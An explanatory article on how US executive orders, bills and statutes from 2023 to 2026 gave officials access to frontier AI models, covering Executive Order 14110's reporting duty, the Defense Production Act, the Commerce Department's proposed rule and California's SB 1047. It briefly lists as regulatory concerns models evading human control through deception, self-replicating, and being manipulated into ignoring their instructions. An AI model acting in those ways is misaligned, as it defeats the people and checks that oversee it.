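# Government access to frontier AI models in US bills and executive orders, 2023 to 2026

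## What government access means, and what US law allowed in 2023

Government access to frontier AI models means anything officials may obtain about or from the most capable general-purpose AI systems: reports on a model, a company's internal records, use of the model for testing, or a copy of the model itself. Between 2023 and late 2026, two presidents, members of Congress and state legislators produced executive orders, bills and statutes on how much access the private companies that build these systems must give. The least demanding measures call for a company to publish an account of its safety practices, while the most demanding would require it to open a model to federal testers before release. Most of what became law is closer to the less demanding end.

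### Terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a paper with contributors from universities, policy institutes and AI companies, used the term only for models that "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". Danger is hard to use as a legal test because nobody knows what a model can do until someone has tried it. Most US texts therefore rely on a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. The usual threshold is 10^26 operations. Developers can estimate a model's training computation before training starts, but it doesn't measure what the model can do. A threshold can therefore miss a dangerous model trained with less computation and cover a large one that poses little risk.

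Training produces model weights, the learned numbers that make up the finished model. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and alter it. Red-team testing is a structured attempt to find a model's flaws or dangerous capabilities. For example, a tester might try to get a chatbot to give instructions for making a pathogen or to break into a practice network. Testing done before the model reaches the public or customers is called pre-deployment evaluation. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), outsiders who get no access before release may be unable to see what the model can do without the public version's safeguards, and limits on the number of queries may leave them with too few results for sound statistics.

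Testers also differ in how much of a model they can examine. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. Black-box access lets a tester type in queries and read the answers, as a customer does. Grey-box access adds some internal information, and white-box access opens the full system, including its weights. Outside-the-box access supplies context such as training data, source code and internal documents. Black-box access is the easiest for a developer to grant, but testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so the result depends heavily on how skilfully they choose them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that third-party access still depended on the developer's discretion and often went no further than queries.

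### Six levels of access

What officials can obtain falls into six levels, listed here roughly in the order in which control passes from the developer to the government.

1. Published statements. The developer decides what to tell everyone, officials included. Example: a safety report that a company posts alongside a new model.
2. Reports filed with an agency. The government decides which subjects the developer must report on. Example: Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, to have the Commerce Department collect red-team results.
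3. Inspection of internal records. Officials choose the documents. Example: in August 2026 Alabama sent OpenAI a subpoena with 16 requests, one of which, as The Next Web reported in *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*, sought the identity of everyone who had ever raised a safety concern about a model test.
4. Third-party audit. An outside private body, usually one that the developer chooses and pays, checks the developer. Example: the compliance audits that companies accepted when they settled data-security cases with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency, which the Institute for Law & AI describes in *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*.
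5. Government testing by agreement. Officials run the tests, and the developer may refuse. Example: the voluntary review of new models in an executive order of June 2026, which The Record covered in *White House unveils pared-back AI executive order*. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, does this kind of work.
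6. Compelled testing. The developer has a legal duty to let the government, or a tester of the government's choosing, run tests on its model. Example: a statute that orders a company to give federal testers an account on an unreleased model and fines it if it declines.

The power to block a release is separate from all six. An agency could test a model, find that it helps with weapons design and still have no authority to keep it off the market. A licensing office could refuse permission based on paper filings, without testing the model.

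The power to take the weights is also separate, because even very thorough testing does not require a copy of the model. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) describes "de facto white-box" access, which lets an outsider indirectly run any process on a system without copying its parameters (its weights). An official who had the weights could also run the model for the government's own purposes or change it, and a thief could steal the government's copy.

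### Comparing one instrument with another

Two laws can both use the word "testing" and differ entirely in force. The differences come out in the answers to six questions:

- Which developers and models fall under it? A legislator can draw the line by computation, by comparison with existing models, or by money. Some laws reserve their heavier duties for a "large frontier developer", meaning one above a revenue or spending line, and that line differs from law to law.
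- Who tests: the developer's own staff, a private auditor, or officials?
- What may the testers see? An agency limited to black-box queries will miss things that an agency with internal access might find.
- When does the testing happen? It can come before release, after release, or while the company is already using the model internally.
- What follows from a bad result? The answer may be nothing, a published finding, an order to fix the fault, or a ban on release.
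- What is the penalty for refusing, or for giving false information?

### Orders, statutes and drafts

An executive order is a written directive from the president, mainly to the agencies the president runs. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a Congressional Research Service report, explains that these orders have legal effect only where the president draws on a power from the Constitution or an act of Congress. Orders that rest on the Constitution alone mostly concern foreign relations and the military. To bind a private company within the United States, a president nearly always needs a statute that already grants the power.

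The leading case arose in 1952, when President Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills to keep a strike from halting production during the Korean War. The Supreme Court struck the order down because neither a statute nor the Constitution authorised it. In a concurring opinion that courts still follow, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the act, uncertain when Congress has neither granted nor denied authority, and weakest when the act goes against the will of Congress. An order that compelled AI companies to submit to testing, with no statute behind it, would at best fall into the uncertain category. It might also not last, since, as Richards notes, a later president can generally revoke any earlier order.

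A federal statute binds companies directly and stays in force until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down. It can also displace state law, which is called preemption. A federal "floor" displaces only state rules weaker than its own. A state statute binds companies that do business in the state, but a later federal statute can preempt it. A pending bill binds nobody. A discussion draft has even less standing, because a legislator circulates it for comment before introducing a bill, and any number or duty in it may change. An outline describes a proposed law before anyone has drafted its text.

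### Existing law in mid-2023

In mid-2023, no US statute required anyone to test an AI model. By June, members of the sitting Congress had introduced at least 40 bills that dealt wholly or partly with AI, and none had been enacted, according to Harris (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, another Congressional Research Service report. The previous Congress had passed six of at least 75. Existing AI laws mostly gave instructions to the government itself. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which Harris considers arguably the most expansive, set up a coordinating office and an advisory committee and directed agencies to support research. It also required the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement and standards agency, to write a framework for managing AI risks, which the institute published in January 2023. The Algorithmic Accountability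 Act of 2022, which Congress did not enact, would have had the FTC require companies to assess the impact of their automated decision systems.

Officials could still investigate AI companies under general law. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. In July 2023 the Washington Post published a leaked civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena that precedes any lawsuit, which the FTC had sent to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Mintz (2023), a law firm, counted 49 inquiries and requests for 17 classes of documents. According to another law firm's summary, ArentFox Schiff's *Leaked FTC Civil Investigative Demand to OpenAI Provides a Rare Preliminary View*, the FTC asked where OpenAI had obtained its training data and how it had vetted them, what complaints it had received about false or harmful statements, and whether attackers had manipulated its models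 into ignoring their instructions. The demand was fairly searching, but it sought answers and documents, not a model to test, and the FTC had to tie its questions to possible breaches of consumer law.

Section 6(b) of the same act lets the FTC demand confidential business information for an industry study without alleging any wrongdoing. The agency used this power in January 2024, when its *Order to File a Special Report* (2024) gave recipients 45 days to describe investments and partnerships involving AI developers. The reach of the FTC's authority was in dispute. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee, a senator pressed the agency to explain by 25 September 2023 what regulatory and enforcement authority it had over AI.

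The Institute for Law & AI looked for other powers that a president might use without new legislation, and several come close to a testing duty:

- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act covers transactions with foreign countries and nationals during a declared emergency. The government might use it to make US developers undergo safety evaluations before they sell subscriptions abroad, if courts did not treat model weights as "informational materials", which the act exempts.
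- Federal contracts could include a clause that forbids a contractor to release a large model until outside or government experts have certified it. A company could escape the clause by giving up federal money.
- Export controls could require a licence before a developer sends proprietary model weights overseas. They generally do not reach software that its owner has published, and a rule against publishing weights would face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment.

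No administration had used any of these powers to require a model test, and the memorandum describes some of its own suggestions as novel or open to legal challenge. It gives "no" as its short answer to whether existing authorities could support a full system of tracking and licensing.

### The voluntary commitments of July 2023

The Biden administration had no statute to apply, so it asked AI companies for commitments. On 21 July 2023 it announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had accepted eight. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the text.

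Each company committed to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems" and to developing a detailed testing regime, drawing on independent experts, for every major public release of a new model within scope. Testing would focus particularly on biological, chemical and radiological risks, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, models that use tools or control physical systems, models that can copy themselves, and bias and discrimination. Most of the companies already ran such exercises internally. The agreement by all seven to let outside experts test their systems before release was new, KTVZ reported in *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*.

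In its introduction, the White House described a duty to make sure products are safe "before introducing them to the public", and included external testing in that duty. The numbered commitment is a little looser, because it ties red-teaming to major releases but sets no deadline for finishing it.

The promises about particular models applied only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House's examples of that frontier included GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2. The promises therefore did not cover any model then on the market, or a new model that only equalled GPT-4. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted this limit in its annotated copy of the announcement. The companies did not specify a measure of power, such as a compute threshold, or say who would decide whether a model qualified.

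The commitments gave officials few firm entitlements. The companies agreed to publish reports on significant new models within scope, covering safety evaluations, the results of adversarial testing and the model's limitations, though they could leave out findings on dangerous capabilities that it would be irresponsible to disclose. They also agreed to set up or join a forum for sharing information about risks, and to engage with governments "as appropriate". They did not agree to let a federal agency run tests, to file results with one, or to give outside experts any particular depth of access. The commitments limited access to unreleased weights, which each company would treat as core intellectual property and restrict to people whose jobs required it. In terms of the six levels, the government got published statements and an assurance that outsiders chosen by the companies would do some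 testing.

The companies also accepted no consequences for bad test results or broken promises. The commitments did not require a company to delay a release if its testers found a serious danger. The Associated Press' *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted on the day of the announcement that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The FTC might have been able to act indirectly, since it has long treated false public statements about privacy as deceptive, and a company that advertised outside testing and skipped it could face the same charge. However, such a case would come after the release and would depend on whether the claim was likely to mislead consumers, not on whether the model was safe.

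The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Eight more companies joined in September 2023 under a revised text. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) compared each new model with the most advanced one the same company had already produced, rather than with the whole industry. This change brought in developers whose best models trailed those of the leaders. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments "an important bridge to government action" and said the administration was preparing an executive order.

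## Executive Order 14110: reporting red-team results to the government, October 2023 to January 2025

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, three months after the first seven companies accepted the voluntary commitments. Most of the order instructs federal agencies, but Section 4.2 directed the Secretary of Commerce to make developers of the largest models tell the government what they were training, how they protected it and what their safety tests had found. The Federal Register published the text as *Executive Order 14110* (2023).

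### Which companies had to report

The Secretary had 90 days to impose the duty on companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop potential dual-use foundation models". Under the order's definition, a dual-use foundation model learns from broad data, generally without human labelling, has at least tens of billions of parameters, and works across a wide range of contexts. It must also perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performs well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples of such tasks:

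- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, against a wide range of targets
- evading human control through deception.

A model met the definition even if its public version had safeguards against these uses, so a company could not avoid reporting by training its chatbot to refuse dangerous requests.

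The order added interim thresholds, which applied until the Secretary set others. The reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genetic sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The lower threshold fits poorly with the definition's requirement that a model work across a wide range of contexts, since a model that handles only genetic sequences hardly does. But it covered specialised biology models that the general threshold would probably have missed.

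The order also required anyone who owned a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and computing power. The interim threshold was a set of machines in one data centre, connected by fast networking, with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. At full capacity, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days. The order also used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to direct the Secretary to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to report foreign customers who used their machines to train a large model.

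### What they had to report

Developers owed the government three kinds of information, "on an ongoing basis":

1. Training plans and security. Companies had to describe current and planned work on dual-use foundation models, including the physical and cyber protections around the training process.
2. Possession and protection of the weights. The government would learn who owned and held the weights and how the holder guarded them, but it would not receive a copy.
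3. Red-team results. Companies had to report how a finished model performed in red-team tests based on guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and what they had done to meet safety objectives.

The order gave NIST 270 days to write that guidance. In the meantime, companies had to hand over the results of any red-team testing they had done on four subjects: helping with biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replicating.

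Section 4.2 of the order required a company to report the red-team tests it "has conducted" but did not require it to run any. A company that had never tested its model for help with biological weapons therefore had no result to report on that subject. The law firm Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) overstates the requirement when it says that the order "requires red-teaming" for certain models. The wording for the period after NIST's guidance does imply that companies would test, and a developer with no results might have faced awkward questions from the Commerce Department.

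Section 4.2 gave officials no right to run a red-team test themselves. They could not demand an account on an unreleased model, put their own questions to it or repeat a test whose result they doubted. The section set no deadline tied to a model's release, and a bad result had no legal consequence. It provided the second of the six levels of access, reports filed with an agency.

Other parts of the order prepared officials to test models. The Department of Energy had to develop tools for evaluating whether AI systems could produce nuclear, biological, chemical and other threats. The Department of Homeland Security had to study the misuse of AI for such weapons, in consultation with AI companies and outside evaluators. It also had to send the President recommendations on regulating models, including possible "requirements for safety evaluations". Neither instruction required companies to give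 the government access to their models, and the administration left the question of compulsory evaluation for later.

### The power behind the duty

Section 4.2 cited the Defense Production Act of 1950 as its statutory basis but did not name a provision. The Institute for Law & AI concluded from the order's wording and later Commerce Department statements that the main provision was section 705.

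Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, codified as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, lets the President obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". He may require reports, make people keep records, take sworn testimony, and inspect "books, records, and other writings, premises or property", as he judges necessary or appropriate to enforce or administer the Act. In 2003 Congress amended the section to confirm that the power includes studies of how well US industry can support the national defence. Before using the power, officials must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry and make sure that no responsible agency already has adequate data. A 2012 executive order delegated this authority to the Commerce Department, which passed it to its Bureau of Industry and Security, the office that also runs export controls.

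If a company disobeys a subpoena, the government can ask a federal court to order it to testify or produce documents, and the court can punish a further refusal as contempt. Wilful failure to comply with section 705 is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a company that can afford to train a frontier model, so the pressure to comply comes mainly from the risk of contempt and of an individual going to prison. Section 705 also lets companies request confidential treatment for the information they hand over. Officials may not then publish it unless the President determines that withholding it would be contrary to the interest of the national defence.

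A power to demand information does not obviously include a power to test models. A company can report what it already knows or can find in its files, but a test produces new information and requires somebody to run the model, using computing time and staff and perhaps giving outsiders access to an unreleased system. The best textual argument for testing under section 705 would be that a model is "property" and that inspecting it means running it. However, the word appears in a list with books, records and premises, and the court order that backs a subpoena extends only to testimony and documents. A neighbouring section gives the argument some support by allowing courts to enforce any provision of the Act by injunction, but the Biden administration did not rely on this argument.

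Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, distinguished the Act's information-gathering power in Title VII, which Biden had used, from its stronger powers in Title I. Title I lets the President put government orders ahead of other customers' orders, require companies to accept contracts, and allocate materials and services on conditions he chooses. Rozenshtein was writing after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against the AI developer Anthropic in a dispute over restrictions on military use of its models. He called a move from Title VII to Title I "an enormous escalation" and noted that the broader powers in Title I were largely untested. It is unclear, for example, whether they can force a company to supply something it does not already make.

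The Institute for Law & AI had earlier considered whether Title I might support a partial licensing system, in which the government would allocate scarce AI chips only to developers that met its conditions, which could in principle include a model test. Its memorandum described the approach as unprecedentedly aggressive and unlikely, because no president had used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War.

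### Was the Act being stretched?

In November 2023, Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* predicted that attention would turn to whether a president could use an executive order to compel private companies to disclose information. According to the Institute for Law & AI, those who objected to the order's use of the Defense Production Act included Republican elected officials, libertarian commentators and some technology lobbying groups. They argued that the Act was about production, not restriction, and that AI was not a national emergency. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* urged Congress to reconsider the Act and weigh targeted reforms before renewing it.

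In *Executive Orders on AI*, a paper for the free-market Mercatus Center, Mehra (2025) accepted that the broad language of section 705 of the Defense Production Act would give the President significant discretion to require reports from AI developers. But she argued that this discretion extends only to enforcing or administering the Act, whose purpose is to secure goods and services critical to national defence. Presidents had used the Act for weapons materials, energy and pandemic supplies, usually because something was scarce or might become so. In her view, AI models were not in short supply, and the reports seemed more useful for designing future regulation than for producing anything.

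Mehra added that a court might look to *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, in which a federal appeals court required a clear link between an executive order and the purposes of the statute behind it. Mehra also thought judges might extend the major questions doctrine to an order like this one, though they have mostly applied it to agency regulations. Under that doctrine, courts hesitate to find that Congress has granted a power of great economic or political significance unless it has clearly done so.

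The reply begins with the wording of section 705, which does not require a national emergency and expressly covers studies of industry. Congress has also repeatedly widened the Act's definition of national defence, which now includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, says that the Act contains many different authorities and is not limited to military matters. The Institute for Law & AI memorandum called the public arguments against section 4.2 "legally dubious".

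The Commerce Department gave its own defence of the reporting requirements in September 2024, in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The department wrote that makers of military aircraft, surveillance equipment and cybersecurity software already used AI and would need the most capable models to stay competitive. It argued that the government therefore needed to know which companies were building such models and whether more action was needed to stimulate their development. The government also needed to know how developers tested and secured the models, because the armed forces could not rely on one that failed unpredictably or that an enemy could disable. Finally, it needed information about dangerous capabilities so that the defence industry could prepare for adversaries who used them.

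This account answers part of Mehra's objection. She attributed aims such as labelling AI-generated content and preventing discrimination to the reporting duty, but those phrases come from the order's general statements of purpose and policy. Section 4.2's stated aim is the continuous availability of "safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defence, and the four subjects it listed for interim testing all concern dangerous capabilities. Her doubt about how officials would use the reports is harder to dismiss. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced its proposed rule, it called the information vital for ensuring that the technologies "meet stringent standards for safety and reliability", which sounds more like regulation than a survey of suppliers.

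The indefinite reporting duty was also unusual, as the Institute for Law & AI acknowledged. The bureau had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of particular industries, and had last surveyed the AI sector in 1994. When Congress renewed the Act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush objected that collecting such data from companies in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of Americans in business. His remark has no legal force, but he was objecting to a power he would himself have held. In 2026 Lawfare published a similar argument, that governing frontier models through Title VII ran counter to the marginal role Congress had intended for that title.

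Nobody had sued by July 2024, and the order's later revocation left no duty for a developer to challenge. Mehra thought a president could still lawfully use the Act to require developers to evaluate and train their models to counter hostile uses of AI, such as cyberattacks on defence networks, if the order addressed a specific threat and a tangible defence need. Such an order would come closer to a testing mandate than section 4.2 did.

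### The survey of January 2024

Under the order, the Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) had named OpenAI, Microsoft and Google as the kind of companies that would have to respond.

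The department announced the new duty on social media, saying that companies had to report "vital information", especially AI safety test results. By July 2024, according to the Institute for Law & AI, no further details of the requirements were public and the department had not issued a proposed rule. The proposed rule that followed in September was the first public document to give the survey's date.

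### The proposed rule of September 2024

A single survey could not provide ongoing information, so on 11 September 2024 the bureau published a proposed rule for regular reporting and gave the public a month to comment. The rule would not bind anyone until the bureau issued a final version.

The Federal Register text sets out a two-stage process. Each quarter, by 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, a company would email the bureau if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations, planned to start one within six months, or was acquiring a large computing cluster. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an unclear one. A developer planning in early April to start a large training run in September would notify the bureau by 15 April and answer questions about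 the run months before it began. A company that no longer had anything to report would still have to confirm this each quarter for seven more quarters.

The questions had to cover the order's three subjects, and the bureau added a fourth: other information on the safety and reliability of models, or on "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security". The draft rule's introduction attributes the fourth subject to section 4.2 of the order, but the published order lists only three. This addition would have let officials ask about almost anything relevant to safety, including tests on subjects outside the order's list, but they could not have required a new test or run their own. The draft rule also let a company release a model between quarterly notifications, without waiting for the bureau to read any results.

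The proposal raised the networking speed that defined a large cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. It also dropped the condition that all the machines be in one data centre. That condition would have let a developer avoid reporting by splitting a cluster between two sites. A separate survey would cover models trained mainly on biological data. The proposal's definition of "company" included universities and research centres.

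Few organisations would have had to report. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, all of them well-resourced technology companies, and that the general threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use". It put the paperwork at 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents. Split among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months' work for one employee. The reporting itself is therefore hard to call a heavy burden, though the estimate excludes what a company would spend on running tests or on protecting the secrets in its answers.

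In *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024), the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, recommended wider quarterly reporting to give a more accurate picture of red-team results. It also proposed a registry of large collections of chips and a confidential channel for employees to report information vital to national defence. The channel would have addressed a basic weakness of the scheme, which was that the government would learn about a model's dangers from the company that hoped to sell it.

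The department never issued a final rule, so quarterly reporting never began. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, lists the proposal as neither enacted nor finalised. The January 2024 survey remained the only reporting exercise under section 4.2 that the department had made public.

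### The revocation of January 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. According to the U.S. Code, he did so in section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, one item in a long list. CIO Dive reported that Trump had called the requirement to submit safety test results overly burdensome and harmful to innovation.

The instruction to the Secretary of Commerce lapsed at once, along with the duty to collect reports "on an ongoing basis" and the interim thresholds. The proposed rule lost its main purpose, which was to carry out section 4.2. Because no regulation was in force, the new administration did not have to repeal one through the slower process of public notice and comment.

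The revocation left Section 705 in place, along with the 2012 order that delegated its powers, so the Commerce Department could in principle have sent AI developers another survey without a new presidential order on AI. Congress had extended the Act through September 2026, as Rozenshtein noted that February. The federal AI Safety Institute's testing agreements with developers were also separate from the revoked duty, because the companies had agreed to them. Some of the revoked order's tasks reappeared in Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, although the later order made review of new models voluntary.

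Very little is publicly known about what the government collected. The proposed rule in the Federal Register says that the bureau had used its survey to gather information called for by section 4.2, but it does not name the companies that answered, give any test results or mention any action officials took because of them. Section 705 still keeps the answers confidential, so the public cannot tell whether they revealed anything the companies had not already published.

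## California's SB 1047: third-party audits and the 2024 veto

In 2024, while the Commerce Department was preparing its reporting rule, the California legislature passed a bill that would have made AI developers hire outside auditors. Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, on 7 February. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists ten amended versions before the final one. The Assembly passed the bill 49 to 15 and the Senate passed it 29 to 9, according to Wiener's office (*Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*; *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, so none of its duties took effect.

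### Which models the bill covered

The enrolled bill, meaning the final text that both houses approved, is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). It covered a model in either of two cases:

- A developer trained the model with more than 10^26 operations, and the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices.
- Someone fine-tuned a covered model, which means training it further on additional data, with at least 3 × 10^25 operations and at a cost of more than $10 million.

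The first compute threshold matched the one in Executive Order 14110, but the order had no cost test. Developers would have had to make a reasonable estimate of the cost themselves. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have reset the two compute thresholds each year by regulation. It could not have changed the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation, so the bill would not have covered a model that cost $50 million to train, even if it proved very dangerous.

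In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that training the most advanced models had taken roughly a tenth of the bill's computing-power threshold. On that estimate, the bill covered no model existing at the time.

### What developers would have owed

Most of the duties concerned "critical harm". The bill defined this to include mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a model that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable gravity also counted.

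Six duties bear on what outsiders could have learned about a model:

- **Safety and security protocol.** This was the bill's name for a safety framework. Before training began, the developer had to write a protocol with a procedure for testing whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The procedure had to allow for later changes to the model, such as fine-tuning or the removal of safeguards. The developer had to publish the protocol and send a copy to the state Attorney General. It could redact only what was necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information.
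- **Test records.** The developer had to assess the model before releasing it, and before using it internally for anything other than training, evaluation or legal compliance. It had to record the tests and results in enough detail for third parties to repeat the procedure, and keep the record for five years after the model ceased to be available.
- **Third-party audit.** From 1 January 2026 the developer had to hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance. The auditor would receive unredacted materials "as necessary" and report any breaches, along with an assessment of the developer's internal controls.
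- **Unredacted copies.** The Attorney General could ask for the full protocol and the full audit report. Neither would have been open to public records requests.
- **Compliance statement.** Within 30 days of a model's first release or operational use, and annually after that, a senior officer had to send the Attorney General a signed statement. It had to give the outcome of the risk assessment, describe the testing behind it and assess the risk that the protocol would prove insufficient.
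- **Incident report.** The developer had 72 hours to tell the Attorney General about a safety incident, such as the theft of model weights or the failure of a critical control, if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

The bill would also have protected employees who gave the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner evidence of a breach or an unreasonable risk. This would have given the state a source of information other than the developer's management.

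### Who would have touched the model

The developer's staff would have run the tests. State officials would not have had accounts on the model or the right to choose the test questions. The bill would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve the Government Operations Agency's regulations and guidance, but the board would not have inspected developers.

The bill would have entitled the Attorney General to unredacted copies of the protocol and the audit report, but not to the underlying test records. The Attorney General would have needed a lawsuit or some other investigative power to see those records, although the compliance statement would have described the testing. Even with the records, nobody outside the company could have repeated a test on an unreleased model, because the bill gave outsiders no right to use one.

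It is less clear whether the auditor could have tested the model. "Unredacted materials" most naturally means documents, and the auditor's task was to check compliance, not to measure what the model could do. However, the developer had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and an auditor might have argued that it could not judge this without testing the model. The Government Operations Agency could have settled the question in its binding audit rules, but these were not due until 1 January 2027, a year after the audit duty would have begun. Until then, auditors would have followed whatever counted as best practice.

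SB 1047 would therefore have provided for published statements, reports to officials, limited access to internal records and a third-party audit, but not for government testing, whether voluntary or compulsory.

The bill would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer would have judged the risk first, without applying for permission, and the Attorney General could then have challenged that judgement in court. The penalty would have been up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for later ones.

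These penalties would have applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent risk to public safety. A developer that refused to hire an auditor, without causing such harm or risk, would probably not have owed a penalty. The Attorney General's main recourse would have been to ask a court for an injunction ordering the audit.

### How the bill changed between February and August

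| | Introduced, February | Assembly committee version, June | Enrolled bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main coverage test | More than 10^26 operations, or similar performance | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million | Same as June |
| Full safety protocol | Sent to the Frontier Model Division | Sent to the Frontier Model Division | Available to the Attorney General on request |
| Third-party audit | "As appropriate" | Certificate from an accredited auditor required before release, from 2028 | Annual audit from 2026, with no certificate required |
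| Developer's certification | Under penalty of perjury | Under penalty of perjury | Signed statement, with no perjury clause |
| State overseer | Frontier Model Division | Frontier Model Division, under a five-member board | Government Operations Agency, with a nine-member board |

The first version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), relied on a "positive safety determination". Before training a model, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out dangerous capabilities. If it could, it would certify this under penalty of perjury and avoid most of the other duties. If it could not, it had to follow a safety protocol and test the model after training.

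A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would have received the certifications and protocols. In the March version of the bill, its other duties would have included issuing safety standards, advising the Attorney General on possible violations and setting up accreditation for outside certifiers (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024).

The California Chamber of Commerce objected that a developer could not know what a model was capable of before training it. By June the bill called the determination a "limited duty exemption". The Assembly privacy committee removed it, so every developer of a covered model would have to assess the model. The committee agreed that the timing made no sense, and thought it illogical to exempt some very large models from a bill based on the premise that very large models are risky.

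The same committee made third-party audits compulsory. From 2028, a developer could not release a covered model without a certificate of compliance from an auditor accredited by the Frontier Model Division. This was the closest the bill came to giving a state-approved outsider a say over release. The enrolled bill required audits two years earlier but dropped the certificate, so a developer could have released a model despite a critical audit report, unless a court stopped it.

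The best evidence of what the industry wanted changed is a letter of 23 July from Anthropic (2024), the developer of the Claude models, to the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Anthropic declined to support the bill as it stood and offered its support if legislators accepted all of its amendments. Several of these concerned the state's power to check on developers:

- *Enforcement before harm.* Anthropic wanted the state to act before a catastrophe only if a company failed to write, publish or follow a protocol, lied about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. The company would decide what the protocol contained. Anthropic argued that the science was too young for the state to know which precautions worked, and pointed out that it had found many ambiguities in its own safety policy the first time it applied the policy to a product launch.
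- *The Frontier Model Division.* Anthropic wanted it abolished, on the grounds that it would have a broad and vague mandate and no firsthand experience of building frontier models.
- *Perjury.* Anthropic called criminal penalties inessential to the bill's aims.
- *Repeatable tests.* The bill then required developers to specify their tests before training. Anthropic said this was impractical for a training run that might last months, and asked legislators to expect less precision.
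- *Outside testing.* Anthropic warned that the text could be read as prohibiting external testers from trying a model until the developer had already tested it.

Wiener amended the bill in mid-August. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, listed the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division and gave its three most important tasks to the Government Operations Agency: updating the compute threshold, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. They also removed the perjury clause, though existing law on submitting false documents to a public agency would still have applied. Developers would record specific tests before release instead of before training. They would have to take "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence cases, rather than give "reasonable assurance"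 that a model was safe.

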